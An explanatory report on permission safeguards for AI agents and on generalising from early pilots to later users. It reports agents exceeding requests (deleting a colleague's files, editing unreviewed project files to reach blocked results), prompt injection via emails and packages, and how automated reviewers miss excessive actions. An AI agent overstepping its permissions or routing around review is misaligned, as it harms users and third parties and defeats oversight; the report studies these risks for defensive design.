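Independent researchers have tested automated review on harder cases. In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) wrote 128 requests for jobs such as cancelling a computing task or clearing out old files, and deliberately left unclear which items the agent could touch. On this test set, called AmPermBench, Claude Code's automated review let through 81% of the actions that went too far.

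One reason is that 36.8% of the 253 actions that changed something were edits to project files, which automated review skips. When the usual command wasn't available, agents sometimes got the same result by editing these files. But the reviewing model missed 70.3% of the excessive actions it did check, and it blocked 31.9% of the acceptable ones. Ji and colleagues stress that this doesn't contradict Anthropic's figure of 17%, since ordinary work contains far fewer ambiguous requests than their tests did.

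In *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested newer versions of three programming agents on the same requests. In one request, the user asks the agent to delete old experiment files without saying whose. The answer key permits deleting only the user's own files, but the agent also tries to delete a colleague's, and the reviewing model approves.

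| Agent | Excessive actions approved | Acceptable actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 13 of 24 (54%) | 19 of 52 (37%) |
| Codex | 78 of 84 (93%) | 12 of 116 (10%) |
| Qwen Code | 28 of 35 (80%) | 15 of 49 (31%) |

The difference between the two kinds of action was not statistically significant for any of the three, so the reviewing models may have done no better than blocking at random. The figures for Claude Code are also unreliable. When the researchers had its reviewing model judge the same 24 actions twice more, it approved 10 in one run and 16 in the other.

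But the reviewing models couldn't have known most of the rules. Of the 143 excessive actions, 132 broke only limits that weren't in the request or in anything the agent had looked up. Yang and colleagues then added one sentence to each request saying which items the agent could change. The reviewing models' error rates on the same actions fell to 8% to 26% for excessive ones and 2% or 3% for acceptable ones. When the agents redid the tasks with these sentences, none of them attempted an excessive action.

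This result helps people who can describe their limits in advance. Later users may find that hard, especially if they don't know which files are shared or what the agent can delete. Yang and colleagues took their sentences from the answer key, so every one was correct and complete. They didn't test the partial or mistaken instructions that a beginner might write.

Users know some things that a reviewing model doesn't, such as whose files they meant. Approval prompts might therefore work better than automated review on ambiguous requests, if the prompt shows whose files the agent is about to delete and the user reads it. Neither study had people judge the same actions, so nobody knows whether people would have done better.

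### Permission designs for people outside software

Yan's August 2026 experiment better reflects the situation of later users because it excluded anyone who worked in the software industry. One group wrote their own rules, another judged all 18 actions individually, and in a third, a model decided which actions needed the user's approval.

| | Approving every action | Automated review | Own rules |
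|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Unrequested actions blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Average number of prompts | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Average time spent on permissions | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |

After adjustment for the order and type of action, the blocking rate differed by 20.1 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1) between people approving every action and people writing their own rules. Most of the rules were "ask", so the people who wrote them still made most of the decisions. The gap between writing rules and automated review was 14.5 points, but it was no longer statistically significant after Yan corrected for the number of comparisons.

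Unlike automated review in Claude Code, Yan's version never blocked anything itself. It let eight harmless actions through and asked the user about the other ten, including all seven that went beyond the request. People in this group therefore faced the same seven important decisions as people asked to approve every action, and seeing eight fewer prompts didn't lead them to refuse more.

A model that blocked all seven would have protected people better by Yan's measure, but it would also have stopped some actions they liked. At least 84% of each group said yes when the agent offered, unprompted, to call the airport to confirm a flight. Far fewer approved a public post saying the user was travelling.

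Yan's participants refused a much larger share of unwanted actions than Anthropic's testers did. The two experiments differ too much to compare directly, but Yan's prompts numbered at most 18 and described each action in plain language. Approval prompts may work reasonably well for beginners when they are rare and easy to understand.

The less protected rule-writers felt about as much in control as everyone else, so a company that picks its default by asking customers whether they feel in control could easily pick the wrong one.

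### OpenClaw outside expert hands

OpenClaw leaves much more of its security to the user. This suits someone like the security engineer with the spare laptop, who knows what to lock down. But Zheng, Tan and Lin (2026) argue in *Understanding and mitigating the risks of OpenClaw for non-technical users* that a growing share of its users lack technical training, and that its default settings grant extensive access with little protection.

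In March 2026, Krebs reported that hundreds of OpenClaw control panels were open to the public internet, exposing keys and other credentials. Versions released before the end of January also had a flaw that let an attacker take over the agent if its owner clicked one malicious link. OpenClaw would connect to the attacker's address without asking and send a token that gave full control. A prompt before the connection might have alerted some users, but a beginner would have had little idea what it meant.

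Zheng and colleagues describe three obstacles for these users. Some don't know that a danger exists, because the warnings are full of jargon. Others have heard of it but can't tell from the documentation what to do, and some know what to do but lack the skill to change the settings. Zheng and colleagues base this argument on earlier research on usable security and didn't measure how many OpenClaw users face each obstacle.

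Earlier research makes this plausible. For *Why Johnny Can't Encrypt* (1999), Alma Whitten and Doug Tygar gave 12 people 90 minutes to sign, encrypt and email a secret message, using a program that experts respected for its security. Only four managed it, and three accidentally sent the secret unencrypted.

Zheng and colleagues propose an add-on that checks OpenClaw's settings and guides the user through repairs. This lowers the skill required, but the people who most need the add-on still have to hear of it, install it and trust it. Trusting it is difficult in a marketplace that contains malicious add-ons. Zheng and colleagues cite an analysis of 67,453 submissions to OpenClaw's marketplace in which three security scanners rarely agreed. All three flagged only 0.69% of the add-ons that at least one flagged as malicious. Safer default settings would protect people who never learn there is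 a problem.

### Should an agent begin with tight limits?

A strict default can mean that the agent asks before every action, or that it can reach very little. The second kind suits beginners better because it doesn't depend on their attention or knowledge. For example, even a clever attacker can't use an agent to empty a bank account it can't reach. When automated review first came out, Willison wrote that he still wanted agents to run by default in a sandbox that restricts files and network connections by fixed rules.

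But such an agent also can't pay a bill. Anthropic calls sandboxes safe but high-maintenance, since the user has to configure each new ability. A beginner who only wants help with an inbox may respond to the first refusal by granting the agent every permission at once.

The same objection applies to constant prompts. Gusto, the software company, adopted automated review because approval prompts were pushing its engineers towards bypassing all checks. Suppose a quarter of dangerous actions happen in bypass mode, in line with the share of Claude Code sessions that started that way in June 2026. A default of asking each time would then stop only 75% of dangerous actions, even if everyone else caught every one. Automated review stopped 83% of Anthropic's 52 real cases.

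The answer can change if automated review is less reliable. In Yang and colleagues' test of ambiguous requests, Claude Code's automated review stopped 46% of excessive actions. Asking users to approve each action would do better if the three-quarters who kept their prompts caught more than about 61% of dangerous actions. If they caught 13.6%, as Anthropic's testers did, asking would stop only about 10% overall.

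However, the one-quarter figure comes from early users, who were readier to change their settings. If later users mostly keep the default, few will find bypass mode. They are more likely to approve prompts without reading them, or to give up on the agent. The early users who complain about prompts are therefore the most likely to respond to strict defaults by switching off every check, and a company that listens mainly to them may overestimate that risk for everyone else.

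### Letting a second model decide

Automated review requires nothing from the user, so it is an attractive default for people who can't judge a shell command. Fatigue doesn't affect it, and in Anthropic's experiment it caught more than six times as many dangerous commands as the testers did. It also did better in Anthropic's comparison of flagged sessions, though differences between the users who chose each mode may explain that result.

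The weakness of automated review is that everyone gets the same reviewer. If an attacker finds a harmful action that the model classifies as routine, it will probably work against a large share of users. Willison gives the example of a software package whose instructions tell the agent to download some files before running the tests. The download command runs a second package, which steals the user's data. He couldn't see how any version of automated review would prevent this, because developers' agents run commands like that all day.

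A careful expert may notice such a trick, but most beginners would approve the command too. Without automated review, beginners would usually be approving commands they don't understand, so its mistakes are a weaker reason for them to avoid it than for an expert. Those mistakes matter more if the agent has access to things whose loss would seriously harm the person. Anthropic advises users to review high-stakes changes personally, but this is of little use to someone who can't recognise one.

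### Different defaults for different people and tasks

A company doesn't have to give everyone the same default. Claude Code still starts with manual approval in organisations that use its configuration for HIPAA, the American law on the privacy of health records. Anthropic also designed automated review never to approve certain actions, such as sending secrets to an outside service. To take one of those actions, the user has to switch out of automated review or run the command personally.

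Many users would probably welcome defaults that depend on the task. The students who tried OpenClaw wanted it to ask before sending an email but cared much less whether it asked before searching a folder. An agent could search freely, ask before it sends or buys something, and leave the bank account disconnected until the user needs it. For reversible actions, Yan suggests a short countdown during which the user can cancel. Yan also suggests that an agent could learn from repeated approvals and propose a narrow rule, such as allowing messages to one colleague.

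To apply such a default, the software has to recognise what each action does, and it will sometimes get this wrong. Yan's system used a language model to sort 120 tools by their consequences, based on their descriptions. In a simulation with "never" rules, it missed 14% of the tools it should have blocked and needlessly stopped 4% of the others. Asking the user about uncertain cases reduced the share missed to 11% but raised the share needlessly stopped to 7%. So a few actions that should require approval would run without it, and the user would have no reason to expect them.

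Defaults that depend on the user are harder to justify than defaults that depend on the task. A company could require more approvals from beginners and relax the rules after fifty sessions, but the number of sessions is a poor measure of skill. In Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment, experience with AI agents made no measurable difference to whether people found hidden mistakes. The company might end up relaxing the rules for people who had only clicked "allow" fifty times. If it asked users how expert they were instead, a confident beginner may claim the looser setting. The task is easier to observe than the person's ability, and a sent email is just as hard to take back whether the agent's user is a beginner or an expert.

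## What can AI companies learn from early deployments?

AI companies usually release an agent in stages, so they have to judge how it will work for millions of people from what happened to the first few thousand. Their evidence comes from employees, invite-only pilots, public previews and logs of ordinary use. Each source includes many people who work for the company or wanted an agent early.

### From employees to the public

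AI companies usually deploy agents to their own employees first. Anthropic tested automated review on its staff's Claude Code sessions, and it keeps an internal log of cases in which an agent misbehaved. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes using records of employees' agents to forecast how a newer model would behave inside the company. OpenAI replayed 120,000 runs of its employees' GPT-5.4 agents with GPT-5.5 and simulated tools.

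An AI company's staff are unusual users. According to Johnston and colleagues, almost all of OpenAI's workers use Codex each week, without limits and with plenty of training. In one week of June 2026, 10.7% of them ran only one agent at a time, compared with 63.9% of people with personal accounts and 67.4% of those with business accounts. Someone who runs five agents needs to know which one requires attention, while someone who runs one may just want to know what it is about to do.

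Johnston and colleagues think OpenAI's workers show how others will use AI later, because the workers' usage in the second half of 2025 looked much like that of outside organisations in mid-2026. In departments such as legal and recruiting, Codex's share of the staff's AI output rose from about 20% to 75% within a month in spring 2026. But the rise happened during an internal campaign with training sessions, which most later users won't get.

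Volunteers from outside the company often come next. In *Piloting Claude for Chrome*, Anthropic invited 1,000 Max plan subscribers to try an extension that lets Claude read pages, click buttons and fill in forms in their browser. Subscribers had to join a waiting list, and Anthropic wanted "trusted testers" who were comfortable with Claude acting for them and whose setups weren't safety-critical or otherwise sensitive. It blocked Claude from financial sites and advised testers to avoid legal and medical ones.

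These conditions could push the pilot's incident rate in either direction. People who are comfortable with an agent acting for them may grant it more access, which gives it more chances to make mistakes. But Anthropic had asked people with sensitive setups to stay out, so the mistakes probably did less damage. The pilot also couldn't show how often the agent would mishandle bank transfers, because the agent wasn't supposed to make any.

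Access then widened quickly, as Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome Release Notes* (2025) record.

| Date in 2025 | Who had access | Some of what was new |
|---|---|---|
| 26 August | 1,000 Max subscribers | The extension itself |
| 16 September | 10,000 Max subscribers | Longer jobs that continue in the background |
| 29 September | Everyone on the Max waiting list | A new model, and work across several tabs |
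| 24 November | All Max subscribers | Scheduled tasks, and approval of a whole plan at once |
| 18 December | All paid plans | Workflows that the user records for Claude to repeat |

Each time Anthropic gave more people access to the agent, it also gave the agent new abilities. If problems per user had doubled in November, either the new users or the scheduled tasks could have been the cause.

By then the pilot had become a public preview open to any Max subscriber. A wide release soon produces far more data than the pilot before it. Yang and colleagues studied 15 weeks of Comet records, and half of all agentic requests in that period came in the three weeks after Perplexity opened the browser to everyone.

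### A million actions

The broadest of these records come from Anthropic's February 2026 study, which also found that more experienced users use full auto-approve more often. Anthropic randomly sampled 998,481 tool calls from its public API, the service other companies use to build products on Claude. A tool call is a single use of a tool by an agent, such as editing a file or sending a message. Claude classified each call from its context.

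About 80% of the tool calls came from agents that appeared to have at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions or a requirement for human approval. A human appeared to be involved in 73% of the calls, and only 0.8% appeared irreversible. Anthropic describes these numbers as reassuring, but they are less reassuring for people who don't use agents yet.

The 73% figure for human involvement is probably too high. When Anthropic checked Claude's classifications, Claude was nearly always right when it found no human involved, but it sometimes found a human where there was none. For example, a conversation can contain a person's message only because the agent is moderating that message. The figure may also miss some human involvement, since a customer's staff may review an agent's work later, where Anthropic can't see it.

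A small share of irreversible actions can affect many runs. If 0.8% of actions were irreversible and they were spread evenly, an agent that took 100 actions would have a 55% chance of taking at least one. They probably cluster, so some agents take many and others take none. An irreversible action needn't be harmful, and Anthropic's example is sending an email to a customer.

Nearly half of the tool calls were for software engineering, and no other field accounted for more than a few per cent. This is partly because Anthropic sampled actions, not agents or users, so an agent that edits 200 files counts 200 times as much as one that sends a single message.

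An average dominated by one field can hide higher rates elsewhere. For example, if 0.2% of actions in the software half were irreversible, the rate in the other half would have to be 1.4% to give 0.8% overall. The overall rate would then rise as agents spread beyond programming.

The sample also mixes real work with tests. Several of the riskiest groups of actions looked like security evaluations, and Anthropic couldn't tell whether the financial trades agents ordered took place. The sample leaves out groups of actions that involved too few customers, so the newest uses may be missing.

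A changing mix of users also makes trends hard to interpret. Anthropic measured how long Claude Code worked in each turn before it stopped. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the 99.9th percentile, which only one turn in 1,000 exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes to over 45. It then fell somewhat, while the number of users doubled between January and mid-February. Anthropic suggests that the fall may have come from a larger and more diverse group of users, or from people returning from holiday hobby projects to more tightly defined work.

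The first explanation doesn't require anyone to change their behaviour. Suppose newcomers double the total number of turns, and none of their turns are long. The longest 0.1% of all turns are then the longest 0.2% of established users' turns, so the 99.9th percentile falls to what used to be the 99.8th. Anthropic could test this by plotting established users' turns separately.

### Finding failures and counting them

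Early users can reveal an agent's failures even if they aren't typical users. If an agent deletes the wrong folder for an expert, it could do the same for a beginner. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how the company let some employees use a model designed to work for very long periods, and monitored what it did. The model misbehaved in ways that OpenAI's tests had missed. OpenAI paused access, built new tests from the failures, and added a monitor that checks a whole run instead of single actions, then restored limited access.

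Companies can also use early logs to learn what heavy users want. Johnston and colleagues found that 26.6% of Codex users use skills, which are saved instructions for particular kinds of task, so OpenAI has a good reason to improve the feature.

A pilot is weak evidence of how often later users will be harmed. If none of 1,000 testers has a serious problem, the company can be 95% confident only that the rate for people like them is below about 0.3%. At a rate of 0.3%, 30,000 of ten million users would have a serious problem.

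Small pilots also attract few attackers. Before the Chrome pilot, Anthropic ran 123 test cases of prompt injection against its own extension. The attacks succeeded 23.6% of the time without the new safeguards and 11.2% with them. Yet the 1,000 testers might not have faced any real attacks, because criminals gain little by designing one for so few people. The risk could rise if the product became more popular.

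Data from past users can predict the near future quite well when a product is already widely used. OpenAI used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations to forecast how often new models would show 20 kinds of undesirable behaviour after release. The median forecast was wrong by a factor of 1.5, so a true rate of 10 in 100,000 might be forecast as 15. OpenAI also tried the method with 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a collection available to outside researchers, and the average error was a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for its own recent data. This gives a rough idea of how much accuracy a company loses by using conversations from a different source.

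But a chatbot with an established user base changes more slowly than an agent whose user numbers double in six weeks. OpenAI's method also can't measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages, and it covers only people who let the company use their data. It forecasts how often a model misbehaves, but the harm also depends on which permissions the user has given it and whether they have a backup.

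### Reweighting a pilot

If a company knows how its testers differ from the public, it can adjust for the difference. Suppose 1,000 people join a pilot, 900 of them experienced with agents and 100 of them novices. If 18 of the experienced users (2%) and 8 of the novices (8%) have a problem, the overall rate is 2.6%.

The company expects 70% of its eventual users to be novices. Reweighting means giving each group's rate the weight that the group will have among the public:

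0.30 × 2% + 0.70 × 8% = 6.2%

The estimate is now more than twice the pilot's overall rate, although the company hasn't collected any new data. But most of the estimate depends on 8 cases among 100 novices, and with so few cases, the true rate for novices could plausibly be anywhere from about 4% to 15%. Even if the experienced users' rate is exactly 2%, the estimate for the public ranges from roughly 3.5% to 11%.

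A pilot with 500 people from each group would narrow that range to about 5% to 8%, if the rates stayed the same. The company wouldn't need more testers, but it would have to turn away experienced people who are eager to take part and recruit novices who may not be.

Reweighting can't correct for groups missing from the pilot. If no tester has medical records on their computer, the company has no rate to multiply by the share of the public who do. It could use the rate for other testers, but that assumes the groups are alike, which is what it needed to find out.

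The method also fails if volunteers differ from other people in the same group. The 100 novices in the example chose to join a pilot of an unfinished agent. They may be bolder than most novices, or more willing to learn how it works. If novices who didn't volunteer would have problems at a rate of 12%, the right estimate for the public is close to 9%, and if their rate would be 5%, the right estimate is about 4%. The pilot can't show which rate is closer to the truth. More volunteers would make the estimate more precise, but it could still be wrong by just as much.

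The company could also reweight by age, occupation or the number of connected accounts. Each adjustment corrects for a difference the company has measured, but it may not have measured the ones that matter most, such as how carefully people read prompts. The 70% figure is itself a forecast of who will use the product.

### Letting chance choose the default

A company can test whether a setting prevents harm by randomly assigning new users a default, which they can still change. For example, it could start half of 20,000 new users with approval prompts and half with automated review.

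| | Start with approval prompts | Start with automated review |
|---|---|---|
| New users | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Use automated review | 20% | 80% |
| Have a serious incident | 2.0% | 1.4% |

Chance decided who started with which default, so the two groups should contain similar shares of careful people, beginners and people with dangerous jobs to do. Offering automated review as the default therefore reduced incidents by 0.6 percentage points. But the offer changed the setting for only 60% of people. The company can divide the difference in incidents by the difference in uptake to estimate the effect of using automated review:

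0.6 percentage points ÷ 0.60 = 1 percentage point

Among people who use automated review because it was the default, it prevents about one serious incident per 100 people. With these numbers, the 95% confidence interval is about 0.4 to 1.6 incidents per 100 people.

Researchers already use this method to study AI tools. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026), randomly giving students permission to use AI raised their use of it by 65.9 percentage points, the figure this method would divide by. *Generative AI in Action* (2026) reports an experiment at Alibaba, which gave some customer-service workers an AI assistant. They used it in only about a fifth of their chats, so the study estimates the effects of access and use separately.

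Dividing in this way requires several assumptions. The default has to change which setting people use, and it has to affect incidents only through that setting. The second assumption would fail if a message about the new default made people more careful, whichever setting they chose. There also can't be anyone who would choose automated review only when it isn't the default. One person's setting can't affect another person's incidents, though it might when colleagues share a project. And the company has to detect incidents equally well in both groups.

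The result applies to the 60% whose setting follows the default, not to the 20% who would use automated review either way or the 20% who would avoid it either way. At Alibaba, workers with less time in the job and lower customer ratings used the assistant more, so the effect of using it there applies mainly to people like them. People who keep whatever default they get are the right group to study when a company is choosing one.

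The experiment would also compare the new default with whatever those people would otherwise have used, which would be careful approval for some Claude Code users and bypass mode for others. It would show the average benefit of changing the default, but a careful user might gain nothing.

Even a perfect experiment covers only the people who sign up while it runs. The company could repeat it every few months with a small share of new users to see whether the benefit differs for later users.

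Anthropic could have run such an experiment in August 2026. It changed the default later for Enterprise customers than for others, but comparing the two groups wouldn't be a fair test, because large organisations differ from individuals in many other ways. Keeping approval prompts as the default for some users for another month would have given much stronger evidence than the comparison of flagged sessions. Anthropic might object that it would have been wrong to withhold automated review from half of its users when it already believed it was safer, but those users would only have kept the default they already had for a month longer.

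### Who takes part in academic studies

Independent researchers could catch some of what the companies miss, but they often recruit the same kinds of people. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) began with a study of 12 people supervising an agent that uses a web browser. All 12 worked for a large technology company and were familiar with agents. One task was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to an aquarium, and 10 of the 12 attempts ended with a wrong answer.

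Twelve of the 17 people Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed worked at the researchers' own company. This wasn't intended. The researchers recruited through professional contacts and referrals, and developers elsewhere hesitated to take part, partly because of confidentiality agreements. They did choose heavy users deliberately, arguing that such people show new practices early and that problems which trouble experienced developers are probably worse for everyone else.

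If people who know agents well accept a wrong answer, newcomers probably will too. The same reasoning applies to other problems, though not to good habits. Heavy users may write lists of things an agent must never delete, but that is no reason to expect beginners to do the same.

*Why Johnny Can't Use Agents* (2025) comes closer to the experience of later users, since all 31 participants were new to agents. But the researchers found them through social media and Prolific, a website for recruiting research participants. Most already used chatbots and similar tools frequently, and 23 were men.

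Researchers who look for traces of agents in public code can't tell a developer who avoids agents from one who uses them without leaving a trace. Murphy-Hill and colleagues avoided this problem in their Microsoft study because they had a list of every engineer who could have used the tool, so they knew who hadn't. They can therefore say much more about who starts early, but only among Microsoft's engineers.

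### Should the keenest users go first?

Companies argue that some failures appear only when an agent is in real use. When it announced the Chrome pilot, Anthropic wrote that internal testing can't reproduce the requests people make, the sites they visit or the way malicious content appears in practice. OpenAI drew a similar lesson from its long-running model, writing that "no fixed evaluation suite can anticipate every behavior".

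If failures are unavoidable, it makes sense for a few willing people to encounter them first. A company can pause a pilot of 1,000 people far more easily than a product with ten million users. Volunteers also have a better idea of the risks they are accepting than someone whose employer switches an agent on for them. If the company fixes the problems volunteers find, later users get a safer product.

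Critics can reply that the volunteers aren't the only people at risk, since a tester's inbox also holds other people's messages. In one of Anthropic's tests before the new safeguards, a malicious email led Claude to delete the user's messages without asking. In a real inbox, those messages might have included a colleague's only record of an agreement.

A pilot can also make a company too confident. Anthropic expanded its extension from 1,000 invited testers to every paid plan in less than four months, with attack tests as well as the testers' experience to guide it. But a company that relied mainly on a low incident rate among volunteers without sensitive setups could expand to people with much more to lose before learning how often they would be harmed.

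Early users' experience can also influence the rules for everyone else. In its February study, Anthropic advised policymakers against requiring people to approve every action, because experienced users tend to monitor an agent and step in when necessary. It warned that such rules would "create friction without necessarily producing safety benefits".

Anthropic's evidence for this habit came overwhelmingly from software engineering, where people can test an agent's work before they release it. The company acknowledges that the shift may be slower or different in fields where checking the work takes as much expertise as doing it. Its advice may still be right, since its later experiment suggests that people approve most dangerous commands anyway. But the behavior of experienced programmers is little evidence that a new user in an accounts department would notice a bad payment in time to stop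 it.

Companies can answer part of this criticism without giving up staged releases. When Anthropic expanded its Chrome pilot from 1,000 to 10,000 people, it could have reserved 1,000 of the new places for randomly chosen subscribers who hadn't joined the waiting list. Many would have declined, so those who accepted would still have been volunteers. But Anthropic would have known how many people refused, and could have compared the problems that invited users and waiting-list users had.
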